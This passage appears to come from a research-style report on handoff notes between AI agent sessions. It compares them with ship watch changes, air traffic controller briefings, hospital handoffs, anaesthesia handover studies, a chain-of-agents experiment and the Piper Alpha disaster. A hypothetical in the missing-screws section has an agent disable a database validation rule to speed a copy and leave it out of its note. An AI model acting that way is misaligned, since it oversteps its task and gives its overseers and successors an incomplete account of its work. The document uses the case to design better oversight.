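The third substitute is closer to a real read-back because it happens while the predecessor is still running. The harness starts a fresh session, gives it only the draft note, and asks what the job is, what state it is in, what comes next, what is forbidden and what the note leaves unclear. The predecessor compares the answers with its own history and rewrites the note. The fresh session has never seen the work, so it can't fill gaps in the note from memory.

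A fresh reader of KC and Budathoki's sample note would immediately ask about the line "adjusted the branch that normalizes the affected value", because nothing else in the sample identifies the value. They shortened the sample for printing, so the full notes may have been clearer.

The pilot for *The Agent Board* comes nearest to a measurement, because its successors worked from the note alone and mostly left blank the number that was missing from it. A blank like that would show the writer what to add, but the researchers used the answers only to score the notes, so the pilot doesn't measure how much a note improves after a reader has tested it. They also knew beforehand which facts mattered. In real work, somebody has to think of the questions, and a reader that doesn't know about the order on the old tables won't notice that it is missing unless the harness includes a question about what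 is forbidden.

The choice of reader may also matter. Cohen and colleagues argue that when a diagnosis is uncertain, two people who think alike may be less safe than two who think differently, because they can agree on the wrong answer. A fresh session of the same model is likely to share the writer's habits, so it might accept "rounding error" as readily as its predecessor did. A different model could be a better critic, but this is also untested. Even a good critic would have only the note to work from. If the predecessor compared the row counts of the wrong tables, every reader will repeat that the counts matched, and only someone who checks the database will find the mistake.

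## Checking the note against the actual state of the work

The rules for ships' officers and air traffic controllers require the incoming person at every change of shift to look at the ship or the traffic as well as listen to a colleague.

### Taking over a watch at sea

The STCW Code contains the international standards for training seafarers and keeping watch. AMSA's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), a booklet from Australia's maritime regulator, reprints the part on changing the watch. Before taking over, the relieving officer, as sailors call the incoming one, must satisfy himself about the ship's position, confirm its intended track, course and speed, and note any dangers he expects to meet. The Code also lists what he must check personally:

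- the master's standing orders and special instructions;
- the ship's position, course, speed and draught (how deep it sits in the water);
- tides, currents, weather and visibility, now and as forecast, and how they affect course and speed;
- the procedures for manoeuvring with the main engines;
- the navigational situation, including which equipment works, the errors of the compasses, the ships nearby and the hazards ahead.

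The master's orders are on this list, so it isn't enough for the outgoing officer to pass them on. *Watch relief*, a maritime academy's assessment for student officers, requires the student to read the standing orders and the night orders. The student must also compare the GPS position with one worked out by dead reckoning, which uses the ship's course, speed and time since its last known position. If the receiver is wrong, the two positions will probably disagree, and the student can notice this without a colleague's help. The student then identifies the important navigation marks in sight and checks the radar.

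*Excerpts from the 2010 STCW Code* requires the relieving officer in a ship's engine room to find out what work is going on, who is doing it and what could go wrong. The officer must also check the fuel and water tanks, and whether the engine-room log is complete. The outgoing officer must have recorded what happened to the machinery during the watch. After maintenance, the record must include the equipment worked on, the safety steps and who took them, partly "for the benefit of relieving officers", who could not learn all of this from an inspection alone.

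The Code also sets out when a handover must be delayed. An officer may not hand over the bridge to someone he has reason to think cannot keep the watch, and must tell the master instead. At night, the relieving officer may not take over until his eyes have adjusted. If the ship is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard, the outgoing officer stays in charge until the manoeuvre is over. In port, he finishes any important operation under way unless the master or chief engineer orders otherwise.

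Agents often change over at worse moments, because a session may stop when its context window is full, whatever the agent is doing. The hardest point for KC and Budathoki's successors to take over was the middle of a repair, the sort of moment the Code tries to avoid. A harness could apply the same rule and not allow a session to end while the agent is copying a table. But an agent with a full context window can't stay late as a ship's officer can, so the harness would have to keep some of the window free for the agent to finish or undo the copy before writing its note.

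### Changing controllers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prescribes how American air traffic controllers replace one another during a shift. An appendix to the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), the order that contains their procedures, divides the change into four steps:

1. **Preview.** The incoming controller goes through a checklist and reads the displays that show the status of equipment and current conditions. He watches the traffic, listens to the radio, and matches the aircraft to their flight information. Then he tells his colleague that he is ready.
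2. **Verbal briefing.** The outgoing controller explains anything abnormal that the displays don't show, then covers the weather, the traffic and the state of communication with each aircraft. The incoming controller asks questions, and the outgoing one must answer them completely.
3. **Assumption of responsibility.** The incoming controller states or signals that he has taken over. The outgoing one releases the position and notes the time.
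4. **Review.** The incoming controller checks and updates what he has learned. The outgoing one goes through the checklist, displays and written notes again, points out anything missing or wrong, and watches to see whether his colleague needs help. Only then does he sign off.

The incoming controller does the preview before the briefing, so he already has a picture of the traffic when he hears his colleague's account. This probably makes him less likely to accept a mistake, just as the ward nurse knew from reading the medical notes that the doctors had cancelled a scan. The FAA's reason for the preview is different. It wants everything passed on with the least work, and if the incoming controller reads the routine items himself, the two need to discuss only the rest.

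Both controllers are responsible for a complete and accurate briefing, and the incoming controller must resolve anything unclear before accepting the position. The order warns of "major problems" when people rely heavily on memory without supporting routines or reminders, and advises controllers to record anything that may matter to a successor as soon as they can, not at the end. Since 9 July 2026 it has also told them to use the checklist throughout the briefing. The FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* says that each position's checklist needs a review every year and that facilities should record the briefings as far as practicable.

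Neither the STCW Code nor the controllers' order includes evidence of how well its procedure works or how often people skip steps. But both come from industries with long experience of accidents, which is a reason to take them seriously.

### Missing screws on a tail

Inspectors find only what they can see. On 11 September 1991, Continental Express Flight 2574, a twin-engined Embraer 120, broke up in the air over Texas, killing all 14 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the accident to maintenance the night before. Mechanics were due to replace the deicing boots, rubber strips that break up ice, on the front edges of the horizontal tail. The evening shift removed the screws from the top of both the left and right edges. The night shift replaced the right boot, postponed the left one, and returned the aircraft to service with 47 screws missing from the top of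 the left edge, which came off in flight.

Nobody had recorded on the work cards that the screws on the left were out. The Embraer's horizontal tail sits on top of its fin, too high for anyone on the ground to see the gap. No inspector checked the left side before the flight. A written record, a visible gap or an inspection might have saved the aircraft, but the night shift had no particular reason to look at a part it had not worked on.

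The rules for ships' engineers cover much of this. Under them, the evening shift would have had to record the equipment it had worked on, and the incoming engineer would have had to ask about all work in progress, including jobs he did not expect to continue. An engineer in port would normally also have to finish an important operation before going off duty.

An agent can leave the equivalent of a missing screw. Suppose the first session on the payment database turns off a rule that rejects payments without a valid customer, because this makes copying faster. It stops before turning the rule back on and doesn't mention it in its note. The successor finds that the row counts match and the tests give the same result as before, so the problem goes unnoticed until the new database accepts a payment without a valid customer. A note written at the end of the session includes the change only if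 the agent remembers it. Recording the change as soon as the agent makes it would be safer, and the controllers' order advises this for status information.

### Merging a log with a person's report

System logs and people's reports tend to have different gaps. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, tested what a program gains by combining them. They had 13 students play a simple computer game set in a hospital with five patients. For each patient, the player had to fetch an item from a storeroom, then find a named colleague and bring back information, and some patients then wanted something else. Players had ten minutes, interrupted halfway by a two-minute memory game. Nobody could finish, so each player left one unfinished task per patient. They then had five minutes to write a report for someone who had never seen the game.

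The game also logged the rooms each player entered, the people they spoke to and the items they picked up. It did not record what anybody said, so only the player knew what a patient had asked for.

The researchers' program turns both accounts into short statements of fact, such as "Lily is in Room 1" or "Lily needs a certain medicine." It matches the statements and labels each one as confirmed by both accounts, present in only one, or disputed. If the accounts conflict, it keeps both statements. It deletes statements that later events have made outdated, such as the one about Lily's medicine once the log shows that she received it. A language model then writes a report from what remains.

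The scoring estimated how much searching each report would save a successor, and how much wasted effort its false statements would cause. The units come from a model of the game and have no meaning outside it. With GPT-4.1-mini as the language model, the median results were:

| Report | Search effort saved | Cost of false statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The player's own report | 159 | 136 |
| Log and player's report, merged by the program | 549 | 46 |
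| Log only, through the same program | Significantly less than merged | 0 |
| Direct summary of log and player's report | No significant difference from merged | 180 |

The merged report saved about three and a half times as much effort as the player's own. Most of its false statements came from the players, who had misremembered names, rooms and details of the tasks. The program could correct these only when the log contradicted them. The direct summary, which the model wrote in one step from both accounts, repeated the players' mistakes and added made-up details.

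Adding the player's report therefore made the result more useful but less reliable, and whether it was worth adding depends on how much harm a false statement would do. Bishop and colleagues also calculated a combined cost that counts false statements three times as heavily as missing information. On this measure, the reports based only on the log did better than the merged ones, with a median cost of 275 compared with 370. The researchers chose the weight themselves and drew no firm conclusions from it. A lower weight might reverse the order, but three might be too low for a successor that is about to delete payment records.

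The advantage over a direct summary also disappeared with a stronger model. When GPT-5.6 Terra received both accounts and wrote the report itself, it saved more effort than any other method, with no more misinformation. Its median combined cost was 203, compared with 233 for the researchers' program using the same model. So a capable model may not need the intermediate steps to produce an accurate report, but those steps leave a list of conflicts that a person can inspect, which a one-step summary does not.

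The report doesn't label its sources, so a reader can't tell which statements the log confirms and which rest on a player's memory. Bishop and colleagues suggest separating the two in a later version. Agents' summaries have the same weakness, often mixing what the predecessor observed with what it inferred. A line such as "counts matched at 14:10 (from the log)" would let the successor decide what to check again.

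The experiment has several other limits. The researchers deliberately kept conversations out of the log, which made the players' reports more valuable than they would be in a workplace that records more. The game's log was always correct, unlike many hospital records. Most importantly, nobody continued any of the games from the reports, so the scores only estimate how useful a report would be. A real successor might misread the report, distrust it or overlook the important line.

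The players' reports also contained advice that the scoring ignored. On average, 56% of the clauses in a report described the current state, while 35% conveyed what the player had learned from experience. The share of advice ranged from none to 66%. Players wrote that it was best to deal with one patient at a time, or that most patients would want a message delivered and an answer brought back. This category also included warnings and failed approaches. The players had only just learned the game, so they may have valued such advice more than an experienced nurse would, but the program drops most of it because it keeps only facts about the current state. A system that replaced the predecessor's note with a merged list of facts would also lose most of this advice.

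### Notes that a model drafts and clinicians check

Hospitals have begun to let language models draft handoff notes, which clinicians then check. Bishop and colleagues summarise three recent studies. Hartman and colleagues (2024) compared model-written notes from emergency departments with doctors' own notes and had clinicians judge how useful and safe they were. The model's notes could be useful, but the researchers wanted careful safety evaluation before any hospital adopted them. In Genes and colleagues (2025), emergency staff reviewed model-written summaries and found omissions and mischaracterisations. Chen and colleagues (2026) reported on nursing notes at several hospitals in Taiwan. The model saved the nurses time, but it worked under restricted prompts, and a nurse had to verify every note.

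Most of these systems draft from a single source, usually the patient's electronic record, so the nurse has to add anything she saw or heard but never entered. The nurse who cared for the patient is the best person to notice a false statement, but she may be worse at noticing an omission. Like the interns in Chicago, she already knows the missing fact, so the draft may seem complete to her. If so, a second reader who has not met the patient would help, as would a list of required items. The three studies, at least as Bishop and colleagues describe them, don't test either remedy.

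The time a model saves depends partly on how thoroughly the clinician checks its draft. Comparing every line with the record may take a nurse nearly as long as writing the note herself, but if she only skims the draft, she could sign off a mistake. It would help if the model linked each statement to the entry it came from, so that she could check it in seconds. Some statements would have no entry to link to, and she most needs to check those.

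### What a successor can check cheaply

An agent can check many things faster than a nurse or an officer. It can list the tables in a database, count their rows and run a test in a few commands. But agents that take over work don't always check the notes they inherit, even when told to treat them as evidence, and they tend to follow outdated notes. A harness should therefore probably run the quickest checks itself.

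The table applies this to the note on the payment database.

| Line in the note | Cheap check | What the check leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer and payment tables copied at 14:10; counts matched then | Count the rows in both databases again | Whether the amounts inside the rows are right |
| The application still writes to the old tables | Look for the newest payments in both databases | Whether somebody is about to switch it over |
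| One test fails | Run the test | What the predecessor has already tried |
| Rounding suspected | Compare a few totals that differ | Why the predecessor suspected rounding |
| Do not delete the old tables until a person approves | None in the database | Whether the order is complete, and whether anyone has approved since |

The first three checks take seconds and would catch most changes made since the predecessor stopped, such as a colleague copying a third table overnight. But the checks can mislead when they measure too little, as the level gauge at Texas City did. The row counts would match even if the copy had cut off the last two digits of every amount. The successor should also compare the payments themselves, or at least a sample and the totals.

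The database doesn't show some of what the successor needs to know, such as what the company wants. The old tables may be there because an auditor needs them or only because nobody has deleted them yet, and the database would look the same either way. An agent that knew about the auditor would also avoid changes to the old tables that the order doesn't mention, such as renaming their columns.

The state of the work also doesn't show why the predecessor abandoned an approach. Suppose the predecessor tried the application's export function, found that it shortened long customer names, and deleted the attempt. The successor sees an export function that seems to do the job in one step. It can learn why the predecessor rejected the function only by trying it again, and even then may not notice the shortened names. A sentence in the note would prevent this, and the successor could confirm it quickly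 by exporting one customer with a long name.

Approvals are harder to check, because the database doesn't show whether a person has agreed to something. If the harness saved the company's messages, the successor can read the order itself, as a ship's officer reads the master's. It also needs to read any later messages, since the company may have approved the deletion, or approved it and then changed its mind. If the messages are missing or unclear, it has to ask a person. This may mean waiting until morning, but the delay does less harm than deleting the only complete copy of the payments.

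The company could also have the system enforce the order. If the agent's account cannot delete tables, the restriction holds even when a note omits it, and a successor can find it by checking its own permissions. The note should still explain the restriction, or a successor may mistake the missing permission for a fault and ask an administrator to fix it, much as the Air Canada technician pushed the tagged circuit breaker back in.

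The order of the checks may also matter. A successor that starts with the note will mostly check what the note mentions, so it is unlikely to find the rule that the first session turned off. Controllers look at the traffic before the briefing. Similarly, a harness could show the successor the current tables, settings, test results and recent changes before the note, then have it list whatever the note doesn't explain. The successor might then notice the disabled rule, provided the preview includes the settings. Nobody appears to have tested this order on agents.

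## Losses along a chain of handoffs

A week in hospital involves a dozen or more shift changes, and Claude wrote a C compiler over roughly 2,000 sessions. Each worker usually hears only from the previous one, so a fact lost at one handoff stays missing until somebody finds it again.

### Five doctors in a row

In *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (2007), Bhabra and colleagues had five doctors pass on 20 facts about each of 12 invented patients in sequence. When the doctors only talked, 33% of the facts remained after the first handoff and 2.5% (6 of 240) after the fifth. When they took notes as they listened, 85.5% remained after all five handoffs. With a printed sheet, 99% did.

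The doctors lost the most information at the first spoken handoff. After that, each doctor kept about half of what was left, on average. Nobody can hold 240 facts in mind, and a shorter list is easier to remember. More worryingly, the doctors lost important facts as often as minor ones, which is evidence against relying on people to remember what matters in a quick spoken handoff.

The experiment used only one chain, so a single forgetful doctor could have substantially changed the figures for spoken handoffs. The patients were fictional, so doctors couldn't recover forgotten facts by visiting the bedside or opening the chart, as they could on a ward. The patients' details also never changed, so nobody had to update the printed sheet, and its 99% retention mostly confirms that printed information stays on the page. The advantage of taking notes is harder to dismiss, because retention with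 notes works out to about 97% of the facts at each handoff.

### Text that nobody removes

The easiest way to lose nothing in a handoff is to copy the last note and add to it. Doctors who write in electronic records often do this. The American Medical Association article *Copy, paste, repeat* describes a study of 23,630 doctors' notes written in 2016 at the University of California, San Francisco. In a typical record, doctors had typed 18% of the text and copied and pasted 46%. The other 36% came from sources such as laboratory results.

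Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined all 104 million notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics wrote about adult patients over six years. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to any run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Half of the 33 billion words were duplicates. The share rose from 33% in notes written in 2015 to 54% in those from 2020. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the same author's notes, and the rest came from somebody else's. The method misses paraphrases, so the true share is probably higher, although some matches between authors may come from shared templates.

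Copying keeps a statement in the record whether or not it is still true. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that an error can spread through the copies until nobody can correct them all, but they did not check whether the copied text was accurate.

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examined 173 daily notes by residents in an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. A reviewer compared the copied passages with the prescriptions, test results and orders of the previous 24 hours and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes. Most (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but that was missing from the plan. Another 28% contradicted the record, and 11% were out of date. According to one out-of-date passage, a patient's oxygen reading was improving and staff were stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. The reading had since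 fallen, and staff had restarted the drug.

The study can't show that copying caused all 521. Only the out-of-date statements became more common as the share of copied text rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22). The software showed the reviewer only the copied text, so there is no error rate for typed text to compare with. Some of the facts counted as omitted may have been in sentences the doctor typed elsewhere in the same note.

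Doctors also have a good reason to copy, since staff would otherwise have to search many short notes for what a single long one now contains. A telephone note at Pennsylvania contained on average 42 words that were new to the record, so a reader would have to open about a dozen to find 500 new words. Steinkamp and colleagues would prefer one shared document for each patient, which everybody edits, in a system that keeps the old versions.

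Agents that keep a progress file under git already work roughly this way. A sensible policy probably depends on what each line is about. The instruction about the old payment tables holds until a person changes it, but "row counts matched" may be false later the same day.

### Whether a change of person does harm

A change of staff might also harm patients, however good the notes are. Anaesthesia allows a fairly clean test of this, because one anaesthetist sometimes replaces another during an operation.

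Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, pooled 14 studies and found that patients whose anaesthetist changed had a 44% higher risk of dying in hospital or having a serious complication. The largest study covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. Of those whose anaesthetist handed over their care completely, 44% died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of the others. Adjusting for age, illness, and the type and length of surgery reduced the difference to 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 9.1).

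Caution is needed because handovers don't happen at random. In Ontario, operations with a handover lasted a median of 275 minutes, compared with 180 for the rest, and were more often urgent. An operation may run long because something has gone wrong, and adjusting for length does not fully account for that. Studies that count several handovers in one operation have the same problem. Each additional handover was associated with 8% higher odds of death or serious complications at one American centre, but handovers were associated with no increase at another of about the same size.

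*Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022) describes the HandiCAP trial, which avoided this problem by deciding at random whose anaesthetist would change. Twelve German centres enrolled 1,817 patients with serious illnesses who were due for major surgery. Of those with a handover, 30% died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication within 30 days, compared with 33% of those without. The difference could be due to chance, as its 95% interval runs from 6.8 percentage points lower with handovers to 1.9 points higher. The largest harm consistent with the trial is still smaller than the smallest harm consistent with the Ontario study.

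The trial is the better guide to whether changing anaesthetists is itself harmful. Zou and colleagues still conclude that handovers are generally associated with higher risk, but 13 of their 14 studies looked back at existing records, and adding more studies of that kind doesn't remove a bias they share. The studies' results also differed far more than chance would produce. The trial can't settle how patients fare when a handover happens in the middle of a crisis, because its clinicians knew a change was coming.

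None of the German centres used a standard handover protocol, so the good result didn't depend on one. But an anaesthetist who takes over has much more to work from than a successor with a short note, because the anaesthetist can see the patient and the monitors and ask the departing colleague questions.

### Eight agents and a 300-character note

Liu studied a similar question with agents. Because a program can give every chain the same problems, Liu could separate the effect of changing workers from the effect of losing information. The test consists of 56 small text games, or worlds, with hidden rules. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, two of which indicate the settings the dials need. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, provided that the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent has not completed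 the operation correctly within three moves, everything stops. The agent has to work out these rules by trying things.

An attempt, or life, ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaks a fatal rule or runs out of moves. The agent can earn up to five marks per life, the fifth for reaching the goal. The starting position changes between lives, so repeating the moves that worked last time almost never succeeds, and only the rules are worth passing on.

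The rules of every world fit into 300 characters, which Liu checked with a note stating them for each world. The weakest model tested reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with that note and in 0.6% without it. So if an agent in a chain fails, it is because its predecessors did not pass on the rules, not because it couldn't have used them.

In the chain, eight agents play one life each. Each agent receives a note of at most 300 characters from its predecessor, plays its life, and writes a new note based on what it saw and the note it inherited. For comparison, a single agent plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history. The handoff loss is how much worse the chain does than the single agent, in marks per life, averaged over the last four lives.

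All six models scored lower in the chain than alone. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.41 alone and 3.77 in the chain, a loss of 0.64 marks. The other losses ranged from 0.26 to 0.67. These losses were between 19% (GPT-6 Astra) and 48% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of what the single agent had gained from experience. By its eighth life, a chain had typically got as far as a single agent of the same model does in about four lives.

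### Splitting the loss into parts

The chain differs from the single agent in several ways at once, so Liu added two arrangements that change one thing at a time. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores on the ten worlds where its loss was greatest.

| Arrangement | What each life starts from | What the writer of the note can read | Marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R: ordinary chain | A 300-character note | The inherited note and the life just played | 1.65 |
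| C: chain whose writers see the record | A 300-character note | The raw record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| F: chain without notes | The raw record of every earlier life | (no note) | 4.29 |
| M: one agent | Its own whole history | (no note) | 4.24 |

Neighbouring rows differ in one respect, so the three differences add up to the whole handoff loss:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

For Sol, the total loss of 2.59 is the sum of −0.05 from changing the agent, 0.82 from compressing the record into 300 characters once, and a further 1.82 from writing each note from the previous note instead of from the record. Changing the agent therefore has practically no effect, while working from the previous note accounts for 70% of the loss.

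The results for two other models are less tidy:

| Model | Changing the agent (M − F) | Compressing once (F − C) | Compressing repeatedly (C − R) | Whole loss (M − R) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

For GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, compressing the record once accounted for slightly more of the loss than compressing it repeatedly. For GPT-6 Astra, Liu attributes 82% of the loss to repeated compression, but this figure is a little misleading. Astra's fresh agents did better than the single agent that had processed all the events, and this gain makes the total loss smaller, which raises the share. Without the gain, the share is 60%. It is odd that fresh agents did better. Perhaps the single agent held on to its early guesses, as a doctor may hold on to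 a first diagnosis, while the fresh agents read the same events without them. The gain may also be chance, since its interval only just excludes zero.

These losses are also larger than typical. The ten worlds were the ones where each model lost most, and selecting for a large gap tends to pick worlds where bad luck widened it. Across all 56 worlds, which are a safer guide, letting the writers read the record raised Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, about three fifths of the way to the single agent's 4.41.

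### What the notes lacked

To find out what went missing, Liu listed the rules of the worlds as 323 facts. A model then read each note and answered a multiple-choice question about every fact, with "the note does not say" among the options. A second model gave the same answer 91% of the time.

The agents usually passed on what they had already worked out. If one of Sol's notes had a fact right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. A missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The next agent corrected a wrong fact 16% of the time and repeated it 60% of the time. Wrong facts made up only about 6% of the total in Sol's later notes, so missing facts did most of the harm. By the fifth life, the notes contained half of the facts on average, and they didn't improve after that.

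Liu's explanation is that an agent can only write down what it has understood. Some rules can be worked out only by comparing what happened in different lives. The first agent can't tell that its half of the evidence matters and leaves it out, so the second agent has nothing to compare its own half with.

The payment database could produce the same situation. Suppose the test fails only after a nightly job has posted the day's refunds. The first agent sees it fail and suspects rounding. The second happens to run it before the job and writes that the rounding problem seems to have gone away. The third sees it fail again. None of the agents was careless, but only someone with the times of all three runs could see the pattern, and no agent thought the times were worth recording.

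This account fits the results quite well. On the 13 worlds that Sol could solve within two lives when working alone, its chain lost almost nothing (0.03 marks). It lost 0.62 on the 20 that Sol solved in the third or fourth life, and 1.01 on the 23 that Sol solved later or never. Models lost little on worlds they could not work out even alone, since they had nothing to pass on. The worlds where the four weaker models lost most were therefore mostly ones the two strongest had no trouble with. A better model will probably still lose something at handoffs, but on harder work.

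Access to the record helped writers recover some missing facts. On 12 worlds, Sol's later notes contained 47% of the facts when the writers could read the record and 24% when they couldn't. Even with all the evidence for the facts in the record, writers added a fact missing from the previous note only 16% of the time, compared with 8% without the record.

### Longer notes and different requests

Several changes to the request made little difference. The table compares Sol's marks on its ten worst worlds under each variation with its marks under the ordinary request at the same length.

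| What the writer had to do | Length limit | Marks | Ordinary request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revise the inherited note | 300 | 1.98 | 1.65 |
| Keep a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 300 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Keep the same ledger | 600 | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| Mark what is verified and record what it can't explain | 1,500 | 3.49 | 3.83 |

The ledger is the most surprising failure, because it looks like what a careful engineer would keep. But a ledger has columns for conclusions, and these agents had few. Its headings also use up space, which may be why it did worse than a plain note at 600 characters. The last request came closest to addressing the problem, since it asked for observations the agent couldn't interpret, but it did no better.

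Longer notes helped up to a point. Sol's ordinary chain scored 1.65 marks with 300-character notes and 3.83 with 1,500-character notes, but did no better with 3,000 characters. A longer note has room for what happened as well as what the writer thinks it means, so the next agent can compare the earlier observations with its own.

This complicates Liu's main conclusion, that a summary of unfinished work should come from the record and not from the last summary. With a 300-character limit, access to the record raised Sol's score by 1.82 marks. With a 1,500-character limit, the chains whose writers had the record scored 3.47, and the ordinary chains scored 3.83. That difference may be chance, but the record did not help at that length. So the loss from summarising summaries seems to depend on how tight the limit is. Real handoff notes are much longer than 300 characters, but they also have far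 more to cover, and nobody knows which matters more on a long software project.

The advice is also hard to follow over a long chain. Liu points out that keeping the record requires only storage, but the writer of the next note still has to read it. Eight short games are easy to read in one go, but the record of 2,000 sessions would not fit in any context window, so the writer would have to search it, which requires some idea of what to look for.

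The numbers have other limitations. The worlds are small and artificial, and only the note carries over between lives, whereas a successor on a real project also inherits the files. The models come from two providers, and most of the extra arrangements ran on only three models. Liu, the sole author, has not published the code, so nobody else can rerun the experiment yet. The order of the three parts is more believable than their exact sizes, though even the order differed for Terra.

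### Chains of people who lost little

Psychologists have passed stories and drawings along chains of people since at least Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932). Later theorists, such as Griffiths and Kalish (2007), predicted that when each learner sees only what the previous one produced, what they pass on drifts from the evidence towards what the learners already expect.

Liu based the agent experiment on a human one by Tessler and colleagues (2021), which had much better results. In the human experiment, chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives and then left a message for the next player. According to Liu, the chains improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives.

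The two tests differ too much to show that people are better at handoffs than models. Tessler's players had two lives each and the agents had one, so a player could notice something in the first life and test it in the second before writing the message. Liu adds that the agents met a new starting position every time, so they couldn't pass on a route, and that many of their worlds need more than one life to work out. People may also have used habits from other games to fill gaps in a message, while the agents' worlds used invented words to prevent this. Tessler's players revised the message they inherited instead of writing a new one, but that doesn't explain the difference in results, since revising hardly helped the agents. The obvious way to find out would be to have people play the agents' worlds, which they could do through a graphical version of the same screens, but Liu has not reported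 any results from people.

Bhabra's doctors were also human, but they lost nearly everything when they passed facts on by speech alone. One likely reason for the difference is that a player who receives a poor message can learn the missing rule by playing, while a doctor can't work out an invented patient's blood result. Work on the payment database involves both kinds of information. A successor can rediscover why the test fails, with some extra work, but can't rediscover the order about the old tables.

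## Running logs at sea, in aircraft and in control rooms

Liu's agents lost facts because each writer had little more than the previous note to work from. Ships, aircraft and plants also have long chains of shifts, but besides handing over, their crews usually keep a running log as events happen. An officer who comes on watch on Thursday can look up what happened on Monday, even if everyone on watch in between forgot to mention it.

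### What the rules require

SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, requires ships on international voyages to record their navigation in enough detail to reconstruct the whole voyage. The US Navy's more specific instructions for deck logs require the watch to enter events in chronological order, including changes of course and speed, injuries, damage and collisions. The officer of the deck signs the entries for that watch. To correct an entry, the person who signed draws a single line through it so that the words stay legible, writes the correct version and initials the margin.

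American merchant ships also keep an official logbook, mostly for matters that may end up in court, such as injuries, deaths and offences by the crew. Federal law requires an entry as soon as possible after the event. An entry made on a later day must give the dates of both the event and the entry. The master and either the chief mate or another seaman must sign each entry.

On an American airliner, the captain must make sure every mechanical fault noticed in flight is in the aircraft's log by the end of that flight. Before the next flight, the captain must check the status of each fault logged after the previous flight. Mechanics record what they did about a fault and the date, and the person who approves the aircraft for service signs the entry and adds their certificate number. European rules require the technical log to include outstanding defects that affect how the crew may operate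 the aircraft, and any correction must leave the original entry visible.

The US Department of Energy has some of the most explicit rules for control room logs. Its order on the conduct of operations requires staff at key positions to keep a written log and record information promptly. Each site must have a method for adding late entries and correcting wrong ones without hiding the original, and supervisors must review the logs for accuracy and trends. Guidance from HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, leaves more to each company. It recommends designing logs around what operators need and involving them in any change.

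### An investigator and the next shift

A log has two main readers. An accident investigator may read it months later and needs to know what happened, in what order, and what the people on duty believed at the time. The incoming worker reads it within minutes and needs to know how things stand, what remains to be done and what to watch for.

The rules on corrections mostly help investigators. Suppose an officer enters the wrong course at 02:10, then rubs it out and corrects it at 03:00. The next officer can read the correct course, which is all they need, but an investigator can no longer tell that the bridge had the wrong course for fifty minutes. The rule about checking old faults is for the next captain, as is the European list of outstanding defects, which saves the crew from searching old pages for repairs that nobody has made yet.

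A log in strict time order makes a poor handoff note. If a pump fails at one in the morning and the night shift repairs it by two and plans to test it at nine, the log will contain the failure and the repair but not the test, because it hasn't happened yet. The test is the only thing the day shift has to do. Important entries can also get lost among routine ones. *Process safety and operational integrity rely on effective shift handovers*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, describes this problem at a gas plant in Abu Dhabi, where operators logged key events in registers or spreadsheets.

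Adamson, Lardner and Miller (1995), in *Safe Communication at Shift Handover*, found the same weakness at a large British refinery. Most of its logbooks were ruled desk diaries in which each operator wrote whatever he thought fit. The entries were "largely historical", with little about what should or might happen next. Still, in all fifteen handovers the researchers observed, the incoming operator read back through earlier entries after the conversation to check that he had understood recent events.

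Alan Hobbs, who studied aircraft maintenance for Australia's transport safety agency, concluded that shift handovers work best when they cover problems, possible solutions and intentions as well as completed work. Wilkinson and Lardner quote this advice in *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield* and reprint a similar point from a checklist for NASA's Mars rover team.

### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

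On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 165 of the people on board. The platform had two pumps that injected condensate, a liquid that is mostly propane, into the main oil line. Normally one ran while the other stood by. Maintenance workers had taken the safety valve off the standby pump and covered the opening with a loosely fitted metal plate. When the night shift started that pump, condensate leaked out and caught fire.

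According to Plocher, Yin and colleagues, in *Effective Shift Handover*, neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log recorded the removal of the valve. At the shift change, people discussed the work on the pump, but nobody mentioned the valve. SPE's *Process Safety* explains that there was more than one maintenance job on that pump that day, so an operator who heard about one could think he had heard about them all. The safety valves were also in a different part of the platform from the pumps, so someone standing beside the pump would probably not have seen that the valve was missing.

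The platform had another record, the work permit, which maintenance staff needed before they could start a job. The procedure required craft supervisors to return permits in person to the operator responsible, but they often left them on the control-room desk at the end of the shift, according to AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history*. The operator might then not notice a permit, and he had no chance to ask the supervisor whether the valve was back on. The lead safety operator monitored the permit system but reported no problems, and managers assumed all was well without reviewing the system themselves. Yet a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about it at a meeting at corporate headquarters earlier that year.

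An earlier accident had also given managers a warning. Nine months before the explosion, a rigger died after the night shift improvised during a lifting job without a further permit or enough information from the day shift. The Chemical Engineer's *Lord Cullen Piper Alpha investigator* reports that the company's inquiry into his death did not examine the handover between the lead maintenance workers.

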